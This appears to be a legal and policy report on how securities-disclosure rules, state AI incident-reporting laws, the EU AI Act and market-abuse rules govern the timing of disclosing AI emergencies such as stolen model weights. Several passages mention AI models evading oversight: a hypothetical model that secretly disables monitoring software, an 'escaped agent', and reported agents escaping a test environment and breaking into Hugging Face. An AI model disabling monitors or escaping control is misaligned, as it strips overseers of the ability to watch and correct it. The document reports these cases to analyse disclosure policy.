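The SEC staff's answer does not mention state emergency offices, New York's financial regulator or the EU's AI Office. The same reasoning should apply to them, since a call to California's emergency office does not change how much an incident matters to investors. However, the staff's view does not bind the courts or the SEC's commissioners. It also covers only Item 1.05. Nasdaq's prompt-disclosure rule and the ban on half-truths apply regardless of whom the company has called.

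A state report is not an admission that an incident is material, because the state laws address danger to people and property. But if a company that sells only AI told New York that an incident had made a catastrophe more likely, its lawyers would struggle to explain why a reasonable investor would not want to know about it.

### A report as evidence

Suppose a listed developer discovers on Monday, May 3, 2027, that one of its models has secretly disabled monitoring software on the company's servers. The developer concludes that this is a critical safety incident and reports it to New York and Illinois on Thursday, May 6. Its executives judge the incident material on Friday, May 21, and the company files a Form 8-K on Thursday, May 27, the deadline.

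The SEC might ask what the executives learned between May 6 and May 21 that they had not already told the two states. They may have a good answer, such as needing the time to find out whether the model had also reached customers' data. But the report would show that by May 6 the company understood the incident well enough to explain in writing why it was serious, which would make a slow decision harder to defend as reasonable.

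Investors could use a report as evidence of what executives knew. To win under Rule 10b-5, they must show that the company misled them intentionally or recklessly. In the Google+ case, investors relied on an internal memo warning executives that disclosing the bug would probably attract regulators' attention. A report to a government could serve the same purpose if the company later told investors that such an incident was only a possibility.

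Withholding a report would not necessarily protect the company, because its emails and server logs might prove much the same thing. A prompt report may even help the company by showing that it took the incident seriously. A report would be most damaging to a company that had given investors a different account from the one it gave officials.

### What keeps a report secret?

**Public-records requests.** All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, which let journalists and others request government documents. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate first passed also exempts risk assessments and unredacted audit reports. In New York, the exemption still applies after the office passes a report to another government body. California's law does not specify whether its exemption continues in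 that case, and if the state sent a report to a federal agency, federal disclosure rules would apply there.

These exemptions let officials refuse a request, but they do not clearly forbid them from discussing a report. Article 78 of the EU AI Act is stronger because it imposes a duty of confidentiality. The EU's general law on access to Commission documents has exceptions for public security and commercial interests.

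The state exemptions also have a gap for the most urgent warnings. They cover only reports to the state offices that each law names, but a 24-hour warning can go to any suitable authority, such as a city police department. A warning to the police might still be exempt under the general rules for police investigations, but the AI laws do not guarantee it.

California must publish anonymized, combined information about incidents every year from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. Because so few companies are frontier developers, readers may be able to guess which one was involved, especially if a state received only one or two reports.

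Federal protection depends on the agency and the type of information. CISA can protect voluntary reports through its Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program, as Mascellino notes. The law behind the program exempts protected information from public-records requests and restricts its use in civil lawsuits. But the company must ask for this protection, and the information must concern the security of critical infrastructure. A report on a model's behavior in testing may not meet that second condition.

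The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives similar protection to companies that share technical signs of an attack or ways to defend against one. The act expires on December 11, 2026, according to a headline in the newsletter CyberEyeQ. *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that three dozen business groups have urged Congress to renew it and that leading associations want a ten-year extension.

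A company might instead contact an agency outside these programs, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. The company would probably have to rely on the general federal exemption for confidential business information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), the Supreme Court held that this exemption applies at least when a business normally keeps the information private and the government has promised to do the same.

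**Court discovery.** In American lawsuits, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Neither SB 53 nor the reporting sections of the New York and Illinois laws have a clause that protects incident reports from discovery. The public-records exemptions would not stop investors from demanding the company's own copy, though a judge could restrict who sees it. In most securities class actions, investors have to wait for discovery until the judge has refused to dismiss the case, so they would need other evidence to get that far. The SEC can subpoena the company's copy without waiting.

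CIRCIA will offer much better protection by keeping a report to CISA, and any document a company creates solely to prepare one, out of discovery and evidence. The other side can still obtain the company's other records of the same incident.

Most federal appeals courts have held that a company that shows legal advice to the government can no longer withhold it from opponents in court. CIRCIA preserves the company's right to withhold such advice, but the reporting sections of the state laws have no similar provision. The simplest precaution is for companies to send the states only facts, not their lawyers' analysis.

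CIRCIA prohibits regulators from taking enforcement action based on the contents of a report, according to Fein and colleagues. The state laws contain no such prohibition. California may pass a report to "the federal government", which includes the SEC, and New York's office is itself part of a financial regulator. The SEC, which enforces an AI company's duties to investors, could therefore eventually read a critical safety incident report that the company filed in confidence.

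### Do any of these laws suspend securities duties?

None of these laws gives a company extra time to tell investors. The California and New York laws state that their duties apply in addition to those under other laws, and the Illinois bill used the same wording. A state could not cancel a federal disclosure requirement anyway. Article 78 of the EU AI Act restricts what officials may reveal, but it does not excuse the company from informing the market.

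CIRCIA lets a company skip its report to CISA if it must send substantially similar information to another federal agency on a similar timetable, and that agency has agreed to share it with CISA. A report to CISA does not, however, replace a Form 8-K. Businesses have asked CISA to align the rule with the SEC's requirements, but Fein and colleagues expect any such changes to be limited. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has said that officials gave "a lot of attention" to fitting the rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

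A company that wants to delay public disclosure on national-security grounds must request the delay separately through the FBI, even if it has already notified California, New York, Illinois and the AI Office.

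## Would markets hear of an AI emergency before governments had coordinated?

Whether markets hear first depends mostly on how soon the company decides the incident is material and whom it has told by then. For example, an imaginary US developer has shares that trade only on Nasdaq. Its newest model is so good at breaking into computer networks that only a few vetted customers may use it. On Tuesday, August 3, 2027, the company's security staff find that an intruder has copied the model's weights to an outside server. Nobody has been hurt, and the staff do not know who the intruder is.

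### If the company decides on day 1

Executives meet that afternoon and judge the theft material. The four business days start on Wednesday, skip the weekend and end on Monday, August 9, so the public learns of the theft on day 7.

The US government can learn of the theft on day 1 if the company calls the FBI. That call is voluntary for now, though the pending federal law on cyber incidents might require a report to CISA by August 6. If the developer has signed the EU's code of practice, it must tell the AI Office by about August 8, one day before it tells investors. California, New York and Illinois might receive no report, because a theft that has injured nobody may not count as a critical safety incident. None of these laws requires a report to Britain, Japan or China, so officials there would hear before August 9 only if their spies had taken the model, or if the company or another government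 told them.

The company also asks for a national-security delay. The Department of Justice must act by August 9, within four business days of the materiality determination. If it refuses or doesn't answer, the company files that day, so the theft could become public because an official was too busy to answer. If the Attorney General agrees, the company can delay filing until September 8, or possibly until December 7 with extensions. Without extensions, the four extra business days that the law firm Hogan Lovells (2024) describes would put the filing on September 14.

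With a partial delay, the company might report on August 9 that an intruder had entered its systems but leave out what he took. Governments would gain some time, but a vague filing from a company known for a dangerous model would start people guessing at once.

### If the company decides on day 14

In a variation that differs by one fact, the staff can see on August 3 that an intruder reached the servers holding the weights, but they cannot tell from the logs whether he copied them. The company investigates for two weeks, and its executives judge the incident material on Monday, August 16, so the Form 8-K is due on Friday, August 20.

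| Event | Decision on day 1 | Decision on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Company discovers the intrusion and can call the FBI | August 3 (day 1) | August 3 (day 1) |
| Report due at the EU's AI Office | About August 8 (day 6) | About August 8 (day 6) |
| Form 8-K due if the Attorney General refuses or does not answer | August 9 (day 7) | August 20 (day 18) |
| End of a first 30-day delay | September 8 (day 37) | September 19 (day 48) |
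| End of the longest delay the Attorney General can grant | December 7 (day 127) | December 18 (day 138) |

The later decision delays the filing by 11 days. If the SEC halved the deadline to two business days, a company that decided on August 16 would file on August 18, only two days sooner. In this version, 13 of the 17 days between discovery and disclosure pass before the four-day clock starts.

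The SEC might not accept a two-week investigation when intruders have reached a company's most valuable systems, but the company may have a real excuse if it can't find outside investigators. Satter, in *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*, reported on November 30 that the security firm Sygnia had no capacity for new clients after a wave of intrusions. A leading AI developer has its own investigators and could probably also find outside help, but a smaller listed company might wait weeks for someone to read its logs.

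Governments benefit from the extra 11 days only if they know about the intrusion. If the company calls the FBI on August 3, US officials have 17 days before the filing. If it waits for its executives to decide, officials have only four days, and the thief has a head start of almost two weeks.

### The European Union's rule

Article 17 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation (MAR) sets another timetable for developers whose shares or bonds trade on a European exchange. It requires a company to publish inside information that directly concerns it "as soon as possible". The rule covers companies that have asked for or approved trading in their securities in the EU, so an American company is not covered merely because a German broker trades its shares without its involvement.

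If the imaginary developer were also listed in Amsterdam, its duty to publish would arise on August 3, because news that a thief had its best model would be precise, not yet public and likely to move the share price. Unlike under Item 1.05, the executives could not delay that duty by postponing a formal decision.

The company could, however, delay publication on its own responsibility, without asking any government. ESMA's *MAR Guidelines on delay in the disclosure of inside information* (2026), a consultation paper from the EU's securities regulator, sets out three conditions:

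- Immediate disclosure is likely to harm the company's legitimate interests.
- The information does not contrast with the company's latest public statement on the same matter.
- The company can keep the information confidential.

Article 17 sets no maximum number of days for a delay. The company must normally explain the delay to its national regulator in writing, but only after it has published the news. Some countries require the explanation only if the regulator asks for it. So the duty to disclose starts earlier under European law than under US law, but the company has much more freedom to postpone disclosure.

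The condition about earlier statements comes from the Listing Act, a set of reforms meant to make it easier for companies to raise money on EU markets. On June 5, 2026, it replaced a broader condition that the delay must not be likely to mislead the public. The European Commission has since published examples of statements that would rule out a delay, according to Ganado's *Publication of EU delegated regulations supplementing the Market Abuse Regulation*. If a developer had told investors in July that nobody had ever breached the servers holding its models, it would struggle to delay disclosing a theft in August. Delay would be easier if it had said nothing about security.

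The Listing Act also means that companies no longer have to publish the intermediate steps of "protracted processes", such as merger talks, only the final event. A theft looks like a single event, so this change probably would not help the developer. Its lawyers might call the investigation a protracted process, but the investigation only reveals what has already happened.

In a February 2026 paper, ESMA proposed two new grounds for delay that matter more here. One would apply when a company needs time to gather facts after a major incident or cyberattack. The company would need objective reasons and would have to investigate without undue delay. It would also have to publish as soon as investors could properly assess the event, even if details were still missing. If the developer's staff confirmed on August 6 that the intruder had copied the weights, this ground would probably stop applying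 that day, because investors could assess the theft without knowing who was behind it.

The other proposed ground is an order from a public authority to keep the information confidential, for reasons such as public security. ESMA had planned to finish the guidelines by the end of 2026. According to AiSeek's *ESMA adds five new legitimate interests for delayed disclosure under MAR* (2026), an automated news summary, ESMA finished them in October and now accepts a request from an authority. That would be a significant change, because officials can make a request without any legal power to enforce it. However, the summary is weak evidence of the exact wording.

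Article 17 also affects private warnings. A company that passes inside information to an outsider in the normal course of its work must publish it at the same time, unless the outsider has a legal or contractual duty of confidentiality, as the AI Office's staff do. A European-listed developer would be wise to get a promise of secrecy before calling officials in a country where that duty is less clear. Regulation FD, by contrast, generally does not cover conversations with governments.

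### The special delay for banks

Banks and other financial institutions may delay publishing inside information even when the ordinary conditions for delay are not met. They can do so if publication could undermine both their own stability and that of the financial system, if delay is in the public interest, and if they can keep the information confidential. The typical case is a bank that urgently needs to borrow from its central bank and would face a run if depositors found out.

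The bank must first give its securities regulator evidence on each point, and the regulator consults the central bank or another authority responsible for financial stability. If the regulator consents, it must check at least weekly that the conditions still hold. If it refuses, the bank must publish immediately.

This provision would cover a bank that thieves had attacked with a stolen AI model, but not the model's developer, even if the model threatened every bank in Europe. The regulator might therefore allow the bank to stay silent to protect the financial system, while the developer could stay silent about the theft only if disclosure would harm its own interests.

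### Britain and Hong Kong

Britain kept the Market Abuse Regulation when it left the EU. HSF Kramer's *Amendments to EU MAR*, a law firm's summary, notes that the British version also requires disclosure as soon as possible. The Listing Act does not apply there, so a company that wants to delay disclosure must still show that the delay is not likely to mislead the public. The Financial Conduct Authority, which enforces the rule, accepts a short delay to clarify an unexpected and significant event. If the news may leak before the facts are clear, its guidance calls for a holding announcement, a brief notice that more details will follow.

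Companies can disclose incidents quickly under such rules. Marks & Spencer, a British retailer, told the London Stock Exchange on April 22, 2025, that it had been managing a cyber incident for a few days. It later expected the attack to reduce its annual profit by about £300 million. In October, the British operations of South Africa's Foschini Group detected an incident over a weekend, and the group announced it on Tuesday, according to Reuters' *South African fashion retailer Foschini Group's UK arm hit by cyber incident*. But customers and staff soon notice when a retailer's computers stop working. An AI developer would feel less pressure to disclose the theft of a model, because the theft need not interrupt anything.

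Many of China's AI developers are listed in Hong Kong, including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and SenseTime. Zhipu and MiniMax, which sell mainly AI models, joined them in January 2026. Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Ordinance requires a listed company to publish inside information as soon as reasonably practicable after learning of it. The law treats the company as knowing what its officers knew or should have known from their work, so executives cannot avoid the duty by failing to ask.

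The ordinance has several exceptions, known as safe harbors. A company may stay silent if a Hong Kong law or court order forbids disclosure. It may also stay silent about an unfinished negotiation, a trade secret or emergency support from a central bank, but only while the information remains confidential. A model's design may be a trade secret, but news of its theft is not, so the trade secret exception probably wouldn't allow a company to conceal the theft.

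Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission can waive the duty to disclose if disclosure would breach a foreign law, a foreign court order or a restriction imposed by a foreign police force or government under its legal powers. Mainland China counts as a separate jurisdiction for this purpose, so if Beijing ordered Alibaba to keep an escaped agent secret, Alibaba would probably need a waiver before it could rely on the order in Hong Kong.

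Some of these developers publicly release the weights of many of their models, so they have little to fear from weight theft. An escaped agent or the theft of an unreleased model would still raise the same questions as at an American company.

### Foreign companies on US exchanges

Alibaba and Baidu also trade in New York, but as foreign private issuers they file Form 6-K instead of Form 8-K. The SEC gives this status to most foreign companies, unless Americans own most of the voting shares and the business has strong ties to the United States. *SEC Adopts Final Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements for Public Issuers* notes that foreign private issuers have to report only material incidents that they would publicize abroad anyway.

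A company must submit a Form 6-K "promptly" after it makes the information public elsewhere, so the requirement brings existing news to US investors without forcing any new disclosure. If Alibaba discovered a theft on August 3 and disclosed it in Hong Kong on August 5, it would have to submit a Form 6-K to the SEC soon afterwards. If the Hong Kong regulator waived disclosure, the SEC's cyber rule would require nothing from Alibaba, although the US ban on half-truths would still apply.

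The Attorney General has no role in this process. US officials who wanted Alibaba to stay silent would have to ask Alibaba or persuade the authorities in Hong Kong.

### Does a US delay bind a foreign exchange?

A US delay covers only the Item 1.05 filing, so if the imaginary developer were also listed in Amsterdam, it would have to satisfy Article 17 separately. Its announcement there would reach American investors within seconds, so in practice investors everywhere would learn of the incident when the first market required disclosure.

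Foreign regulators may not give the Attorney General's finding much weight, because it permits silence but does not require it. ESMA's proposed ground for delay covers orders to maintain confidentiality, so it would not clearly apply. A company could still argue that the finding showed a legitimate interest in delay, since ESMA's list is not exhaustive. Hong Kong's waiver also depends on a legal restriction, so a company with only the Attorney General's permission would have a weak case for a waiver. A formal American secrecy order would give a company a stronger case for delay in both the EU and Hong Kong, but Item 1.05 does not provide for one.

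A Finnish case suggests that exchanges are unlikely to excuse a company for timing its news to suit another market. Faron Pharmaceuticals, a drug developer whose shares trade in both London and Finland, announced in June 2026 that Nasdaq Helsinki's disciplinary committee had fined it €30,000, partly for how it had timed disclosures between the two markets since 2019. The committee required immediate release in Finland even if the company could not publish in London simultaneously. The fine was small and the case did not involve national security, but the committee treated each market's deadline as independent.

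So far, second listings affect few leading American developers. Disclosure is more likely to come from a developer's investors. SoftBank, which trades in Tokyo, owns a large stake in OpenAI, and the Dutch machine maker ASML, which trades in Amsterdam and on Nasdaq, owns part of the French developer Mistral. If a theft sharply reduced the value of such a stake, the investor might have its own duty to publish once it learned of the theft.

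A foreign government cannot ask the Attorney General for a delay through the normal process. The Department of Justice accepts requests from companies and US agencies, so foreign officials would have to persuade a US agency to make the request. When the SEC was drafting the rule, one commenter proposed letting any competent national, state or local law enforcement authority obtain a delay, partly because many companies operate abroad, but the SEC did not adopt the idea.

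ESMA's proposal gives foreign authorities a larger role. Its definition of a public authority includes those outside the EU, so a valid order from a US or Japanese authority could justify a company listed in Amsterdam in staying silent. The proposal does not mention international organizations, so a United Nations body or a network of AI safety institutes would need a member government to issue the order for it.

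### Who trades before the news comes out?

Even if every government agrees to a delay, share prices may reveal the incident. Mitts and Talley, the law professors whose work the SEC cited, compared options trading in companies that were about to announce a breach with trading in similar companies that were not. They found that before the announcements, the breached companies' put options, which gain value when the share price falls, had unusually high trading volumes and unusually many outstanding contracts. Their data do not identify the buyers, who could be hackers, employees or people who had heard a rumor.

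Later research also points to insiders. *Insider trading ahead of cyber breach announcements* (Lin, Sapp and colleagues, 2020) estimated that insiders avoided losses of about $35,000 on average by selling roughly two months before their companies announced a breach. Some of those sales may have been innocent, but insider trading was proven in the case of Equifax, a credit bureau. The company discovered a huge theft of consumer data on July 29, 2017, and announced it 40 days later, on September 7. Equifax had not officially told Jun Ying, an executive, about the breach, but he worked out from hints that it was the victim. He sold his shares for more than $950,000 on August 28, avoided a loss of about $117,000, and later went to prison.

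Ying's case is worrying for governments that want time to confer, because every office they consult adds more people who know. Suppose each person who knows has a one-in-10,000 chance per day of leaking the news or trading on it noticeably. If 100 people know, the chance that at least one does so is about 6% over the six days before an August 9 filing and 16% over the 17 days before an August 20 filing. If ten governments join in and 1,000 people know, the chances rise to about 45% and 82%. The daily rate is invented, and the calculation assumes that people leak independently, which isn't true of people in the same office. But F5 and AT&T both kept their breaches out of the news for more than two months, so long secrets are possible, at least when few people know and the stakes are ordinary.

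An investor who learned early that a frontier model had been stolen could bet against the developer and also against its cloud provider, its largest customers or the whole technology sector. Such bets might be hard to spot because those shares already trade in enormous volumes.

### What happens when the secret gets out

Under European law, a company loses the right to delay disclosure as soon as it can no longer keep the information confidential. Article 17 applies this to rumors too, if they are accurate enough to indicate a leak. A newspaper report on August 12 that "a US lab has lost a model" might not meet that test, but one that named the developer and the model would. The company would then have to publish as soon as possible, even if the Attorney General had approved its silence until September. The British version has a similar rule, and in Hong Kong most of the safe harbors end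 when confidentiality is lost.

Item 1.05 has no such rule for leaks. During an approved delay, the company can answer reporters with "no comment", but it cannot deny a true story without risking fraud liability. Basic took that risk when it denied its merger talks. Nasdaq might also halt trading in the company's shares and press it to disclose the incident sooner.

The thief has no disclosure deadline and might demand a ransom, advertise the model to buyers or post the weights online at any time. Meta released its first LLaMA model to approved researchers on February 24, 2023, and by March 3 somebody had posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Nobody had hacked Meta, and the model was weak by today's standards, but strangers could download it while the company was still processing applications. If the thief posted the imaginary developer's model in the same way, governments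 would have to respond in public, and delaying disclosure would no longer protect anything.

Victims, journalists and researchers can break the news too. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 break-in five days before OpenAI did. In December 2013, the journalist Brian Krebs reported a theft of card data from Target a day before the retailer confirmed it. Outsiders may also discover that a model has been stolen by recognizing its distinctive style in a new wave of attacks.

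Some researchers have a financial reason to go public. In 2016 the security company MedSec found flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical and told the investment firm Muddy Waters before telling the manufacturer. Muddy Waters bet against St. Jude's shares and then published the findings, and the shares fell about 5% that day. St. Jude disputed the findings, though US regulators later confirmed that some of its devices had security weaknesses. Governments whose plans rely on months of silence have to assume that nobody who knows of a flaw will do the same.

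### How fast can governments confer?

Governments have acted within a weekend when the officials involved already knew each other. US regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday, March 10, 2023, and announced on Sunday evening that they would protect all its depositors. By Monday morning, British authorities had arranged the sale of its UK subsidiary to HSBC. The following Sunday, the day UBS agreed to rescue Credit Suisse, six central banks jointly announced they would supply dollars more often. Because they already had lending agreements with each other, they only had to change the schedule.

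Without such preparation, agreement can take weeks. The World Health Organization learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on December 31, 2019, and declared an international emergency on January 30, 2020. Its expert committee had met a week earlier but could not agree.

Judging by these examples, officials would have enough time to warn close allies, and perhaps to protect a few critical systems, before a Form 8-K filed on day 7. By then they probably could not reach a new agreement among many countries, such as joint limits on who may rent large numbers of AI chips. Such an agreement is a little more plausible if the filing comes on day 18 and officials have known since day 1.

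Sharing the news with China would be harder. On September 25, 2026, after President Trump met President Xi, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as having agreed to establish the channel, which does not show that it was already working. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

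In late September, a Chinese commentary on the business site Huxiu described the channel as still only a concept. It said the two sides had yet to settle who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security, and whether each side may set its own threshold for notifying the other. Based on the order of events, the author suspected that a near miss had prompted the talks. CNN had reported that an AI system wrongly concluded that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear parts to Iran, and that US forces came close to boarding it. Neither government has confirmed the connection.

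Stan (2026) also reported, in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, that the two governments planned a further exchange on AI by November. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

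A working channel could carry a message in minutes, but US officials would first have to decide to send it. If investigators suspected a Chinese group of the theft, the message would amount to an accusation and would alert the thieves that the company had noticed them. If they suspected a criminal gang, officials might still hesitate to admit that an American company had lost control of a powerful hacking tool. They could easily spend six days arguing over whether to send the message. On August 9 the developer would file its Form 8-K, and officials in Beijing could read it at the same time as investors in New York.

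## Does the prospect of publicity deter early private warnings?

In the slower version of the stolen-model example, US officials gain 17 days if the company calls the FBI at once. The law does not require that call, and critics of Item 1.05 argue that the rule discourages it.

They argue that a company that warns the government creates a record of what it knew and when, which makes a slow materiality determination harder to defend. The company therefore has to decide sooner. A finding of materiality leads to a public filing, which may bring a fall in the share price, lawsuits and more attackers. On this view, the company's lawyers foresee these consequences and advise it to warn the government later, write less down, or avoid looking too hard for things it would have to report.

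The prospect of publicity deters a company from calling the FBI only if the call would make publicity more likely, earlier or more damaging. A company that has to file anyway will face the publicity whether or not it calls, so the critics need to show more than that publicity is harmful.

### The banks' petition

In SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2025), five financial trade groups asked the SEC to rescind Item 1.05. They argued that public filings conflict with confidential reports meant to warn other potential victims, that the national-security delay interferes with police investigations, and that ransomware gangs use the rule for extortion. They also said the rule risks chilling "candid internal communications and routine information sharing". According to CFO Dive, the groups added in the petition that companies are already sharing less about incidents with public and private bodies.

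The petition's figures suggest that Item 1.05 filings give investors little information, but they are not evidence that companies have stopped calling the FBI. Of the 32 companies that had filed under the item, nine identified a material impact at first and two more did so in amendments.

The groups returned to the subject in SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (April 2026). They wrote that a public filing leaves agencies such as CISA less time to share the technical signs of an attack before the attackers learn they have been detected. They called the delay process too narrow and complex, and pointed out that it depends on agencies recently affected by long government shutdowns. They also said the process does not reliably prevent harmful disclosures, citing their own experience over 18 months but describing no case. The process can work, however, since AT&T and F5 did obtain delays.

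Banks are also an imperfect test of whether publicity deters *voluntary* warnings. By the groups' own count, financial institutions face at least ten confidential federal reporting requirements, so they have to tell their regulators even if their lawyers would rather they didn't. A US AI developer that loses its model weights may not yet have such a duty. Any warning would then depend more on the developer's own choice, so fear of publicity could do more harm.

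### When would a company call?

A hypothetical listed developer worth $50 billion discovers that an intruder has been in its servers. Its lawyers think it could reasonably judge the intrusion either material or immaterial. The company's value falls by 0.72%, or $360 million, if it files a report, but by 3.56%, or $1.78 billion, if it stays silent and an outsider exposes the intrusion. The percentages come from a study of real attacks, described below, and the dollar figures are invented.

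If the company tells nobody, there is a 10% chance that an outsider exposes the intrusion, so silence has an expected cost of $178 million. If it calls the FBI, there is a 60% chance that it ends up filing. Otherwise it stays silent in public and runs the same 10% risk of exposure. The expected cost of calling is 0.6 × $360 million plus 0.4 × $178 million, or about $287 million. The company is better off calling only if the FBI's help is worth more than the $109 million difference.

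| Situation | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of calling, before any help | When the company calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materiality in doubt, 10% chance of exposure | $178 million | $287 million | If help is worth more than $109 million |
| Materiality in doubt, 30% chance of exposure | $534 million | $430 million | Even if help is worth nothing |
| Plainly material, so the company files either way | $360 million | $360 million | If help is worth anything |

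The prospect of publicity deters a company from calling the FBI only when it can realistically hope never to disclose the incident. Even if the FBI's help is worth nothing, the company should call once the chance of exposure passes about 20%. If exposure cost only twice as much as the company's own announcement, that threshold would rise to 50%.

The sums leave out harm to anyone but the company. If the thief could use the model to do $10 billion of damage to other companies, giving a warning might be worth far more than $109 million to the public but still not be worth it for the company.

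### What lawyers do with the written record

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) that lawyers running the response to a breach frequently refuse to give regulators or law enforcement written documents about it, because sharing the documents could forfeit their legal confidentiality. Lawyers also increasingly tell the security firm investigating the breach not to write a final report. The study drew on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others.

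This is good evidence that fear of lawsuits reduces the information officials receive. But the article appeared before the SEC adopted Item 1.05, so the rule cannot have caused these habits, and repealing it would probably leave most of them in place. The interviews are also more about documents than telephone calls. A company that follows such advice can still tell the FBI that someone has stolen its model, though officials may struggle to get the technical details they would need in an AI emergency.

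The trade groups believe the fear extends to ordinary staff. SIFMA's *SEC Cyber Disclosure Rule Endangers Victims and Fails to Advance Investor Protections* (2025), a press release about the petition, warns that employees may hesitate to discuss cyber risks in case an investigator later reads their messages as evidence of materiality. By contrast, a Finnish study found that the annual cybersecurity disclosures the SEC separately requires led companies to document more internally and made the risks more visible to senior managers, according to Aalto University's *Companies disclose more on cybersecurity*. However, an annual description of procedures is much less frightening to write than a memo during a breach.

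### SolarWinds

The case that most alarmed security chiefs was the SEC's October 2023 lawsuit against the software company SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown. In 2020, SolarWinds had discovered that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to its Orion program, which thousands of customers had installed. The SEC alleged fraud and controls failures over the company's statements about its security practices and its disclosures after the breach, according to *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, 2025).

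The SEC's complaint against SolarWinds quoted internal messages and presentations, including one that called the company's remote access arrangements "not very secure". American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders feared this would "weaponize" honest internal assessments and discourage security chiefs from documenting weaknesses.

In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case, including the claims about how SolarWinds had announced the breach, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025). The surviving claims concerned a description of its security that the company had posted on its website years earlier. The SEC dropped those for good on November 20, 2025. The SEC's official notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), says the decision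 "does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position on any other case".

The dismissal should reassure companies about the current SEC, but it does not bind a future one or affect private investors. The SEC had also settled related cases in October 2024, when four companies breached by the same hackers, including Unisys and Mimecast, paid about $7 million in total over charges that they had played down the damage.

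The SEC did not object to a company's warning the government in any of these cases. Its fraud claims were about public statements that made things sound better than the companies knew they were. A developer that calls the FBI and then says nothing false to investors is in a much safer position than SolarWinds was, though its lawyers may still be wary because that position is untested.

### Does a call bring the filing forward?

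The SEC's staff have said that consulting law enforcement does not make an incident material, and the Justice Department invites companies to call before they have decided whether an incident is material. If companies believed these assurances, a call would hardly change the chance of a filing. If a call in the first row of the table led to a filing 10% of the time instead of 60%, the FBI's help would need to be worth only $18 million to justify the call.

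An early call is also weaker evidence against the company than a late one. On the first day, the company can say only that an intruder has been in its servers and that it is trying to find out what was taken. Two weeks later, it might have to explain that the intruder has its best model. A company worried about its record therefore has some reason to call sooner, while it knows little.

Warning the government early can even delay public disclosure. AT&T contacted the FBI before it had determined whether its incident was material, and the Justice Department then approved two delays. A company with reasons the department would accept has to talk to the government to get a delay. But only two companies have publicly reported getting one, so a lawyer could not promise a client a delay.

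### What does publicity cost?

Companies that file under Item 1.05 tend to lose value, but the losses are concentrated among smaller companies. Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, compared share prices on the day before each of 54 filings with prices five trading days afterward. Prices fell by an average of 3.07%. Companies worth less than $2 billion fell by 7.49%, while larger ones rose by 0.43%.

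Block did not subtract the movement of the wider market, but Ostertág and Stanek compared companies with their industries in *Impact of cybersecurity incidents on stock prices*. In their sample of 48 filings, shares fell by an average of 3.09% after five days and 4.40% after ten. The ten-day result was 4.93 percentage points worse than the industry's. A few failing companies distort these averages. Meta Materials, for example, fell by nearly 62% on the eighth day, which the researchers did not attribute directly to its cyber incident. The two samples also overlap heavily, so the studies do not independently confirm each other.

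On these figures, a very large developer would have little reason to fear the market's reaction to an ordinary breach. But none of the studies can show what the theft of its best model would do to a company that sells only AI.

In their April letter, the trade groups also raise concerns beyond the stock market. They note that investors can sue over errors in a filing that the company had to write before it knew the facts, and that insurers may refuse to pay, arguing that an early filing shows the company already knew of the risk.

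Whether a filing attracts other attackers is more disputed. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank that supported mandatory incident reporting, said in American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* that calling a Form 8-K a roadmap for hackers "is a stretch". The form does not have to name the flaw or the method of attack. Anjelica Dortch of the Independent Community Bankers of America, one of the petitioners, replied that automated AI systems could use even a bare filing to choose which companies to probe. The Bank Policy Institute, another petitioner, wrote that given today's AI models the four-day window "borders on irresponsible" (Roland (2026), in *US SEC should cancel 2023 cyber disclosure rules, banking group says*).

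American Banker contrasts this with a British assessment from 2024 and a Google report from January 2025, which found that AI was mostly helping attackers do familiar things. Both predate the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment and their break-in at Hugging Face, so they are a poor guide to late 2026. Dortch's scenario is plausible, but she gave no example of a filing that led to a second attack.

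### AlphV and MeridianLink

The petition's best-known example of harm is the AlphV gang's premature complaint to the SEC about MeridianLink in November 2023. The gang told the website DataBreaches that it had copied files from the lending-software company on November 7 and the company had not negotiated. MeridianLink dated the incident to November 10 and said it had acted that day and found no evidence that anyone had reached its main production systems (Dissent, 2023, *AlphV files an SEC complaint against MeridianLink for not disclosing a breach*).

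The gang announced its complaint on its website and gave the company 24 hours before it would publish everything, according to the law firm Wiley's *Ransomware Attacker Files SEC Complaint to Increase Pressure on Victim*.

AlphV probably had no hope of a whistleblower's reward, because a named person would have had to claim it. Debevoise's *Hackers Turned Whistleblowers* (2023) explains the tactic as a response to falling revenue. Fewer victims were paying, so gangs looked for ways to make refusal more expensive, such as triggering an SEC investigation.

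Such threats have apparently continued. Erez Liebermann, a partner at Debevoise, told American Banker that attackers have cited the SEC's requirements in negotiations. He added that a mandatory filing gives attackers more leverage by confirming that the theft is material. Liebermann defends companies in such cases, and his firm has helped write a letter urging repeal, but he is well placed to know what attackers say.

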